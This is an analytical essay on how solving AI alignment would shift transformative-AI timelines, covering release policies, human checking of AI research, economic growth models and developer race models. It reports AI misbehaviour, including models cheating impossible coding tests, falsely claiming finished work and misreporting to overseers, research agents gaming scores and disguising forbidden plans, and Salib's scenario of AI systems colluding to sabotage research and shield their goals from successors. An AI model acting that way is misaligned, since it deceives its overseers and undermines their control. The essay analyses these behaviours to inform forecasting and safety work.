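A delay of a few weeks matters a lot to the companies but barely changes a forecast of TAI whose plausible dates span decades. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him calling the year's setbacks "costly delays".

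### How firm is the release condition?

The 2026 delays were short because the developers set their own conditions and could meet them without solving alignment. Solving alignment would matter more if developers required much stronger evidence for later systems, but their written policies give little reason to expect that they will.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to deploy a system of "High" capability only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A system of "Critical" capability also needs such safeguards during development. These levels apply to three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework lists problems closer to misalignment, such as a model deliberately underperforming in tests or undermining its safeguards, only as subjects for further research.

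OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, therefore, over a kind of fault that its 2025 rules did not clearly cover. Its willingness to hold back a valuable product anyway supports the expectation that developers will be careful. But because this standard was unwritten, OpenAI could abandon it without breaking a promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under this rule, either a competitor catching up or a solution to alignment could end a pause.

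Amodei set out his current position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he also wants companies to slow down. He says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. That is a much weaker condition than the one Aschenbrenner had in mind, because a company that stops only on concluding that safety is impossible will continue when the evidence is unclear, whereas one that waits for proof of safety will stop.

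Tech Trenches goes further and doubts that outsiders can learn much from the latest delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Meanwhile, it kept selling new models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The post accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The blogger thezvi is also critical but accepts, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term.

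Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave a more general reason in early 2025 to expect developers not to wait. A safety case is a structured, auditable argument that a system is safe to use in the way its developer plans. Greenblatt calls one "high-assurance" if it shows that existential risk is very low, for example that the company has less than a 0.25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime. He put the chance that companies would make such a case at less than 20% if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at intellectual work. He also doubted that any company would hold back on its own because it lacked one.

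One obstacle is security, because the company would have to protect the model against the world's most capable government hackers. Another is scheming, where a model behaves well to hide its own goals. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence would be favourable enough to lower his estimated probability of scheming to around 3%. Even then, the company would have to reduce the risk by another factor of about 12 to reach 0.25%.

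The company might achieve some of that by monitoring the model and restricting what it can do. But Greenblatt saw about a 40% chance that these measures could not achieve a tenfold reduction without an alignment tax so large that the company could no longer compete. Earlier AI systems could help with the research. On his optimistic estimate, they would add the equivalent of about six years of work, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need a strong safety case themselves.

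Greenblatt expected that waiting for high assurance would take many years and would ruin any company that waited alone. He thought companies would probably continue even if they believed they were creating a 5% existential risk every year. He expected at least some to stop if their leaders thought the risk was persistently above 50%.

The events of 2026 fit his forecast fairly well. Companies paused for days or weeks, improved their precautions and resumed, without anything close to a high-assurance case. They were also more willing to talk about slowing down than he expected. When he wrote, few companies had officially said that slowing AI development for safety might ever be good. By September 2026, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for such a slowdown.

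If companies continue in this way, solving alignment brings release forward only by the time they would otherwise have spent meeting their own lower standard. Aschenbrenner could still be right about later systems, because his argument depends on pressure from outside the company. The incidents of 2026 produced some of that pressure, including a voluntary accord at the White House, but OpenAI and Anthropic still released new models in November.

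How long unsolved alignment delays release depends largely on whether developers demand better alignment from more capable systems. GPT-6.1 Astra is a small piece of evidence that they might. Beaumont reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it also takes the agent further when it exceeds its instructions. If developers' standards rise while alignment methods improve slowly, the gap between readiness and release could grow from weeks to years. Solving alignment would then bring release forward by much more than it would have in 2026.

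Even a strict release condition would affect later dates in a system's life, such as its public release, more than earlier ones, such as its first internal use. Veja quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that the company wants its models to be safe internally too, but sets an extremely high standard for making them available to users. Anthropic's staff also work with unreleased models. The company is now testing a 14-day wait after training before it uses its most advanced new models to make later ones more capable, but customers waited much longer than that for Mythos.

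### How much customers let AI do

After a system is released, customers still have to decide whether to let it work without supervision. For example, a company might pay a person $100 to process an insurance claim. An AI system could do it for $5, a person could check and correct the result for $30, and a mistake that nobody catches would cost $2,000 on average.

If the system goes wrong in 5% of cases, using the AI alone costs $5 plus an expected loss of $100, or $105 per claim. Adding a human checker brings the total to $35, so the company will use the system but keep the checker. If the error rate falls to 1%, the AI alone costs $25 and the company can do without the checker. The two options cost the same at an error rate of 1.5%, where the expected loss equals the $30 cost of checking.

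Alignment can therefore change how much work AI takes over even when it doesn't affect the release date. But the company has to know the error rate, and a model that misreports its own work, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, makes that rate hard to measure and checking more expensive. Errors can also come from a lack of skill. Solving alignment would not help a model that tries to follow the policy but misunderstands a clause.

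Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider whether this need for human supervision could stop AI from causing explosive growth, which they define as world output exceeding its previous peak by more than 30% in a year. That is about ten times the growth rate of today's advanced economies.

Misalignment could prevent explosive growth. A system might perform impressively in the laboratory but be too unreliable in practice for any company to have a reason to deploy it widely. Language models might keep inventing references, so a person would have to check any work where facts matter. People worried about AI acting on its own might also build systems that leave important decisions to humans, and the speed of those decisions would then limit how fast the economy could grow.

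Erdil and Besiroglu treat all of these the same way. Whatever the reason, people still have to do some fraction f of the economy's tasks. The question is then how much output can grow while people remain the bottleneck.

### How much could human bottlenecks limit output?

The answer depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses can make up for a shortage of nurses. If σ is low, the nurses hold everything back. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard formula for output Y:

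Y = A × (average of I^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here I is the input to a task, such as the amount of human or AI labour, and A is the general level of technology. With σ = 1/3, ρ is −2, and the formula simplifies to:

Y = A ÷ √(average of 1/I² over all tasks)

Suppose that every task starts with one unit of input. The average of 1/I² is then 1, and output is A. Now suppose that AI takes over 90% of tasks and supplies practically unlimited labour for them, while people must still do the other 10%:

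1. For the automated tasks, I is enormous, so 1/I² is practically zero.
2. If workers stay put, each remaining task still has one unit of input. The average of 1/I² is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and output is A ÷ √0.1, or about 3.2 times its original level.
3. If all workers move to the remaining tasks, each of these has ten units of input. The average is 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001, and output is A ÷ √0.001, or about 32 times its original level.

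These are ceilings, because no real supply of AI labour is unlimited. The general formulas are f^(1/ρ) if workers stay put and f^((1−ρ)/ρ) if they move, which give the following ceilings for other values:

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 1/3, workers stay | σ = 1/3, workers move | σ = 1/2, workers stay | σ = 1/2, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times | 16 times |
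| 10% | 3.2 times | 32 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that workers move to the tasks AI doesn't do. They think misalignment could quite plausibly block explosive growth if it left 25% of tasks to people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were about 1/3. Output could then grow to at most eight times its original level. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach that limit in about eight years. If automation took 20 years, growth would average only 11% a year.

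They consider both of those values unfavourable. They cite a US estimate that puts the elasticity between capital and labour between 0.45 and 0.87, well above 1/3. They also consider 25% a large share of the economy's tasks, although they admit that alignment problems make it less implausible. They conclude that alignment difficulties are "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

Their model holds technology constant, so output could exceed its ceiling if AI also made scientific discoveries. It also leaves out limits on computing power, which could keep output lower. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. The assumption that workers move between occupations is also optimistic in the short run. An insurance clerk cannot become a surgeon or an electrician in a few months, so the economy would start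 nearer to the 3.2-fold ceiling and approach the 32-fold one only as people retrained.

Misalignment could block explosive growth without delaying TAI. Even a 3.2-fold increase in output equals nearly 40 years of growth at 3% a year, and many people would call it transformative if it came within a decade. By that standard, the date of TAI would depend on how quickly companies adopted AI for the first 90% of tasks, and an alignment solution that let AI do the last 10% would come too late to change it.

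The last tasks matter more when the threshold is higher. In the model with σ = 1/3 and mobile workers, cutting the human share from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,000 times. Solving alignment would probably not achieve that full cut, because people would keep some tasks for legal reasons, because customers prefer a human, or because robots remain clumsy. If misalignment accounted for half of the remaining 10%, solving it would cut the human share to 5% and raise the ceiling to about 89 times.

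The timing of the solution also matters. While companies are still reorganising around AI and automating the easier tasks, the ceiling has little effect because output is far below it. An alignment solution would therefore only have to arrive before supervision became their main constraint, and would not have to speed anything up before then.

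## Trust as a limit on AI systems doing AI research

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. If the next models are better at research, they help more with the models that follow. So far, people have always been part of this loop, choosing the questions, reading the results and deciding what to keep. They stay involved partly because models still lack some skills, and partly because people cannot rely on a model to do what they asked and report honestly on it. Solving alignment would remove only the delay caused by distrust.

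There are good reasons for the distrust. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite two results from developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A more skilled model could not have done the tasks either, but an honest one would have said they were impossible, so its user would not have had to find out by checking.

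### What checking costs

Suppose a research programme would take ten years without AI, and one of those years consists of checks that people must still do themselves. Even if AI did the other nine years' work instantly, the programme would take a year, so it can go at most ten times faster. If people must do a share f of the original work and AI does the rest s times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s)

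Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table compares a programme in which people check a tenth of the original work with one in which better alignment lets AI do half of that checking.

| How much faster AI does its share | Overall speed-up if people do a tenth | Overall speed-up if people do a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 16.8 times |
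| No limit | 10 times | 20 times |

Trust hardly matters while AI does research only twice as fast as people, but it matters a lot once AI is a hundred times as fast.

The effect on dates is smaller than it looks from the table. With AI working ten times faster, the programme takes 1.9 years if people do a tenth of the work and 1.45 years if they do a twentieth, a saving of about five months. When people do a tenth of the work, their checks take one year in total, so however fast AI becomes, halving the checks saves at most six months and ending them saves at most a year.

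The one-tenth share is only an illustration, and the real share could be larger. Researchers accept much of their colleagues' work without checking it, so work from a model they don't trust may need checks that the original programme never included. But people can often check one experiment while another is running, and if researchers are waiting for chips anyway, faster checking saves no time.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude generates more code. Claude now also reviews proposed changes to the company's code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A retrospective test found that this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It saves people time only if they trust it enough to read less code themselves, and it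 is a poor substitute for an independent check if it shares the blind spots of the code's author.

### The companies' own measurements

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026 on how much of their research AI does. The figures measure different things:

| Measure | Result | How the company obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | More than 80% in May | Count of code |
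| Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | About 4 times | Median estimate in a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff |
| Success of Claude on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months | A Claude model judged whether the agent clearly succeeded without corrections |
| Successful OpenAI tasks of 4–8 hours in which a person intervened at least once | Over half, over about six months | An AI classifier judged the sessions and estimated how long a person would need |

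In September Anthropic added an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index counts work that Claude leads under human supervision, so a rising share doesn't mean that people have stopped checking. Outsiders cannot easily tell how generous the ratings are, because Anthropic used its own models to make them.

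In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

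None of these measures separates lack of trust from lack of skill. A researcher who interrupts an agent after three hours may be correcting a bad experimental design (a skill problem) or checking that the agent didn't invent its results (a trust problem). Counting corrections also misses the time people spend reading an agent's work and finding nothing wrong, which is the time that better alignment would save. A company could estimate that time by recording how long each check took and whether the reviewer changed anything. Without such a record, a forecaster shouldn't treat OpenAI's "over half" as the share of tasks that alignment would speed up.

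OpenAI reports that on 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it required staff to run the model in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59%. The amount allocated to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. The restriction concerned security rather than alignment, but distrust of a model's motives could have the same effect. Researchers would carry on with another model, and the delay would depend on how much worse that model was.

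### Can the loop sustain itself?

Faster research does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because good ideas also become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the loop would have to be for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

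- **The return on research** is how much a 1% rise in research effort eventually improves algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is 1.
- **The response of research to capability** is how much research effort rises when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. There is almost no direct evidence about this.
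- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1. Since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by that much.

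Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual productivity gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made staff four times as productive, as in Anthropic's poll, the gain is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The product of the three quantities is then a little under 0.6.

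A loop of that strength still speeds up progress. In this model, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually produces a further gain of almost 0.6%, then about 0.3%, and so on, adding up to a little over 2%. But each gain is smaller than the last, so continued growth depends on companies adding staff and chips.

This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a gain on engineering tasks is larger than the gain in research as a whole. But they also think the response to each new point on the index is increasing. They published in September, before METR reported that users of Anthropic's strongest unreleased model estimated their own gain at about 12 times. Taken at face value, a rise from 4 to 12 times would exceed the 15% threshold if it took fewer than about seven points on the index. Both figures are staff estimates,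 so the rise is a reason to doubt that the loop is still well below the threshold, but it isn't evidence that the loop has crossed it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model, in which a "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The speed of progress alone would not show whether a company had passed that threshold, because the company could pass it before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress quickly for other reasons without reaching it.

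Human checking reduces how much research speeds up as AI becomes more capable. When AI works ten times as fast as people, the ten-year programme takes 1.9 years, one of which is spent on checks. Doubling AI's speed again makes the whole programme only about 31% faster. Each new model therefore speeds up research less than the one before, even if it is just as large an improvement. Better alignment would allow people to check less. If a loop were slightly below the threshold at which each gain leads to a larger one, this could push it over, and alignment could then bring the date forward by much more than the checking time it saved.

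Other things besides distrust could hold the loop back. Cunningham and colleagues also consider shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, and the possibility that AI lacks the judgement to choose good research questions. Solving alignment would remove none of these limits. Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration may stay concentrated in tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Those tasks require the least trust in AI. Acceleration there could improve algorithms quickly while doing much less for the wider economy, which would leave TAI further away than the research figures suggest.

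### Would an AI system hold back from improving itself?

AI systems, like people, may have reason to worry about a more capable system. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI capable of building a better AI would usually have good reason not to. He allows that the AI's "wants" and "fears" may be metaphors. His argument requires only that the AI plans towards goals and so acts as if it had wants and fears.

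Most people who worry about runaway self-improvement assume that a system would improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib replies that greater ability helps only if the improved system keeps the same goal. Training can produce a goal other than the one the developer rewarded. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. It had learned to value keys as well as chests, or instead of them.

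An AI that trained its own successor would face the same problem. It could reuse the reward function it was trained with, but its actual goals might differ from that function, and they would be spread across billions of parameters it could not interpret. The successor could be a stronger competitor with different goals. Salib makes the general point that any person or AI that builds a more capable AI runs this risk.

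Whether the AI waits depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving AI, and aligning the result. Salib expects them to come in that order because each is harder than the last. Most people can follow the argument for the danger, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time around human-level ability, at least if AI systems have any influence over it. Solving alignment would end the wait and bring more powerful AI sooner.

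One objection is that some goals are easier to preserve than others. An AI that only wants to make paper clips might find it easier to verify its successor's goal than one that cares about the many things people care about. This limit would then be weakest for the systems that people should worry about most. Salib's point about unreadable goals partly answers this objection, since an AI can easily pass on a simple goal only if it can find that goal among its own parameters. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it anyway may accept a successor whose goal is uncertain or imperfectly copied.

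Some improvements also leave an AI's goals unchanged, such as running on faster chips or making many copies of itself. Salib answers that getting much better hardware might require building a semiconductor factory, which people would probably notice, and that a large increase in speed could change what a system values. He adds that copies could become rivals if each values only what it produces itself. These replies are weaker against modest steps, such as renting more chips or running copies that shut down after one task, and several such steps could together make a system much more capable.

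The most serious objection for a forecaster is that developers decide when to train the next model. Salib accepts that people might push AI past human level whether or not an AI would choose it. He suggests that AI systems could work together to stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. That would be a serious alignment failure, and a company that discovered it would have good reason to stop using the systems for research. In 2026, models were helping to build their successors because developers told them to, and their success rates were rising. Those rates show no sign of the plateau Salib predicted, though successful sabotage could be hard to detect in them.

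An AI aligned with its developers also has less reason for the hesitation that Salib describes. It would care about preserving their aims rather than its own, so it might warn them about a risky successor and still build it if they insisted. This hesitation therefore matters mainly if AI systems are misaligned and have enough control over research to refuse. Forecasters who expect developers to keep that control should give it little weight.

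### AI systems that do alignment research

More capable AI can also produce progress in alignment. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher, and Fortune (2026) notes that some people hope AI that builds its own successors will make a breakthrough in safety. Alignment and capability would then advance together because better models drive both.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known problems in small open models. The problems included deception, flattery (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

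1. Four agents surveyed the existing research on a problem.
2. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
3. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests whose questions the agents never saw. It rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
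4. The agents read each other's results and tried again.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model scores 60% on a test before training and 80% after, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores across tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement.

The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top-ranked methods also improved results on a test the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for wider testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a final check.

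For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to the results.

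A smaller experiment was closer to how a company might use this. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

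A monitoring system flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a better score by chance. In others, agents used training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of this affected the reported methods, but Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The results are good evidence that AI can speed up work on known problems with good tests. People can use a method that scores well on such tests without trusting the agent that invented it, so checking is only a mild bottleneck. Chen and colleagues do not claim more than that, and they did not test whether the improvements survive long training on other tasks. Agents also cannot work on failures that nobody has found or measured. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in tasks that last for days. Each experiment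 would then take much longer than 30 minutes, and alignment research could fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

An earlier Anthropic project had a similar limit. Its AI agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. According to Anthropic, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

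### Alignment work that is hard to check

Release decisions depend on whether a new model is safe overall, and no single test can establish that. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that people may become confident that a dangerous model is safe even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to deceive them.

Under one proposed plan, each generation of AI would help align the next and gather the evidence that it is safe. Someone must then judge what tests on weaker models or in artificial settings imply about real use. People are often wrong about such questions, and an AI trained on their approval learns to produce work that looks right to them, so the errors that remain are the ones they are least likely to catch.

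Researchers also have to combine the evidence from different tests. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in one case in a thousand. If the same model designed all three and they share a blind spot, they could all miss it in one case in ten. Assuming independence would then underestimate the chance of missing the flaw by a factor of 100, even if every test report were accurate. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to make this problem worse, because copies of a model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

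In many sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment they might be discovered only after a company had deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways forward. One is to train AI on questions people can check and find out whether its reliability carries over to harder ones. The other is to break hard questions into parts that people can judge. Neither yet works well enough for a company to hand its safety decisions over to AI.

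Automation is therefore likely to speed up capabilities research and repairs to known faults before it speeds up overall safety assessments. That would bring readiness dates forward more than assurance dates, as in Soares's model. If AI learned to produce safety evidence that people could check quickly, the gap between the two dates could close. Until then, companies that rely on AI for alignment research need people to check the conclusions that matter most.

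## How competing developers respond to better safety

A developer that finds a way to make its systems safer can take less risk at the same speed, or go faster at the same risk. Its rivals have the same choice, and each company's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. A safety breakthrough could therefore bring transformative AI forward or delay it, even if the method doesn't make systems more capable.

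Researchers have used simple models of races to study how competing developers respond to better safety. These models help identify the conditions under which safety progress speeds up or slows down a race, but they cannot predict dates.

### When safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each equal increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

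A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity: at e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, e is 0.5, and both teams know that one leads by 0.2. If the leader wins with safety s, the other team gets 0.5s. But if the other team cuts its own safety to just under s − 0.2, it wins and gets almost s − 0.2, which is more than 0.5s whenever s is above 0.4. The leader therefore can't set its safety above 0.4 without giving the other team a reason to undercut it, and a safety level of 0.4 leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If e were 1, the limit would be 0.2 and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

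Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and greater enmity between them can each increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Teams take the most care when they know neither.

Their model holds fixed how much speed a team loses for each unit of safety. Suppose a new method halves that loss. In the example with e = 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.8 while giving up exactly as much speed as before, so the whole improvement goes into safety. If another method halves the loss again, the leader reaches full safety and gives up less speed, so it finishes sooner. In this version, partial progress makes the AI safer without changing when it arrives, and only further progress makes it arrive sooner.

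### Cheaper safety can lead to more spending on performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let firms decide how much to spend as well as how to divide it. Each firm buys computing power and uses an amount Xp for performance and an amount Xs for safety:

performance: p = B × Xp^b

safety: s = A × Xs^a ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how productive spending is, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly its returns diminish. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe, which is a form of alignment tax. Safety, s, is the odds that a firm avoids causing a disaster, so s = 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding one. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if neither firm causes a disaster, and each firm loses d if either does.

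Jensen and colleagues use the model mainly to study the price of computing power. They find that, for identical firms, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than a/b. In that case, doubling both kinds of spending multiplies safety by 2^(a − θb), which is less than one. They checked the finding about cheaper computing on many numerical examples but did not prove it.

A breakthrough in alignment is better represented by a rise in A, which makes each unit of safety spending go further. For two identical firms, each firm's best choices satisfy:

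spending on safety = a(½ + d) × s²/(1 + s)³

spending on performance = b × s²/(1 + s)² × [¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + s)]

When A rises, safety (s) rises too. If θ is zero or positive, firms then spend more on performance. They collect the prize only if there is no disaster, so a safer race makes winning more valuable. Spending on safety also rises at first, but it falls once s passes 2, because there is less risk left to remove.

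For example, let a, b, θ and d all equal ½. The table compares the original situation with one in which A is 4.9 times as high. The last column shows a false breakthrough, where both firms wrongly believe that A has risen.

| | Before | A rises 4.9-fold | Firms wrongly believe A has risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's safety spending, as a share of the prize | 7.0% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Each firm's performance spending, as a share of the prize | 3.5% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
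| Chance that neither firm causes a disaster | 56% | 81% | 42% |

The real breakthrough makes disaster much less likely, but it also raises the performance of both systems by about 50%. If the firms had kept their spending unchanged, the chance of avoiding disaster would have been 88% instead of 81%. Giving up some of a safety improvement in exchange for something else, such as speed, is called risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

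The false breakthrough changes spending as much as the real one, but it makes disaster more likely than it was before anyone announced a solution. The model does not include time, but if better performance means reaching a milestone sooner, both breakthroughs bring the milestone forward.

Confidence in alignment can also affect when a firm releases a finished system. In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players compete to deploy AGI, whose value V changes over time. Deployment costs I, and the system is aligned with probability π. If it is misaligned, both players lose D, whichever deployed it. When the winner takes everything and V has reached I/π, a player would rather deploy than let its rival deploy.

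With I = 1, raising π from 50% to 80% lowers that threshold from 2 to 1.25. If V grows by 30% a year, deployment comes about 1.8 years earlier. The size of the disaster, D, doesn't affect the threshold because it appears in both payoffs and cancels out. With D = 5, a player deploys at V = 2, although the gamble would only break even at V = 7. After the improvement, it deploys at V = 1.25 and would break even at V = 2.5, so the gamble is less bad but comes sooner.

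A player that considers itself safer than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance, its threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.625. In this case, the larger the possible disaster, the earlier the player deploys.

The weak point in Tan's model is that it takes a rival's acceleration as given, and so compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. That assumption may be right in the last weeks of a race. But if both developers could wait, waiting would reduce the chance of disaster, and the size of the disaster would matter again.

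### When faster safety research slows a race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow firms to wait and to respond to each other. They released the paper on 24 September, less than two weeks after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The model works as follows:

- Each of two firms continuously chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total progress it has made.
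- Safety research raises a safety threshold, the highest level of capability that is free of risk, at a constant rate g between 0 and 1.
- If the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The chance per unit of time is the hazard rate λ. Pausing does not remove this risk until the threshold catches up.
- A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, which is smaller. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

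When both firms race, they always move at speed 1. In the alternative, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, two equally capable firms race until they reach the safety threshold and then move along it at speed g, without risk. If one firm is behind, it races until it catches up.

Racing or pacing is an equilibrium if neither firm can do better by changing its own behaviour while the other keeps to its strategy. To find out when this is true, suppose the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold and both firms start exactly on it. Measured against current profits, the two options are worth:

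pacing forever = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

racing forever = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Below that cutoff, pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing, whatever its rival did.

A firm needs a stronger reason to slow down if its rival will race regardless, because it gives up more than it would if both slowed down and it gained from having a slower rival. If the firm leads and is on the threshold, dropping from speed 1 to speed g for a moment removes the risk λ but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

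Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither gains by slowing down if the other will keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader whose payoff is 0.3448 if it races from the start. If it slows until its rival catches up, it then has to race anyway and its payoff is 0.3396. The leader therefore races, even though the difference is only 1.5%.

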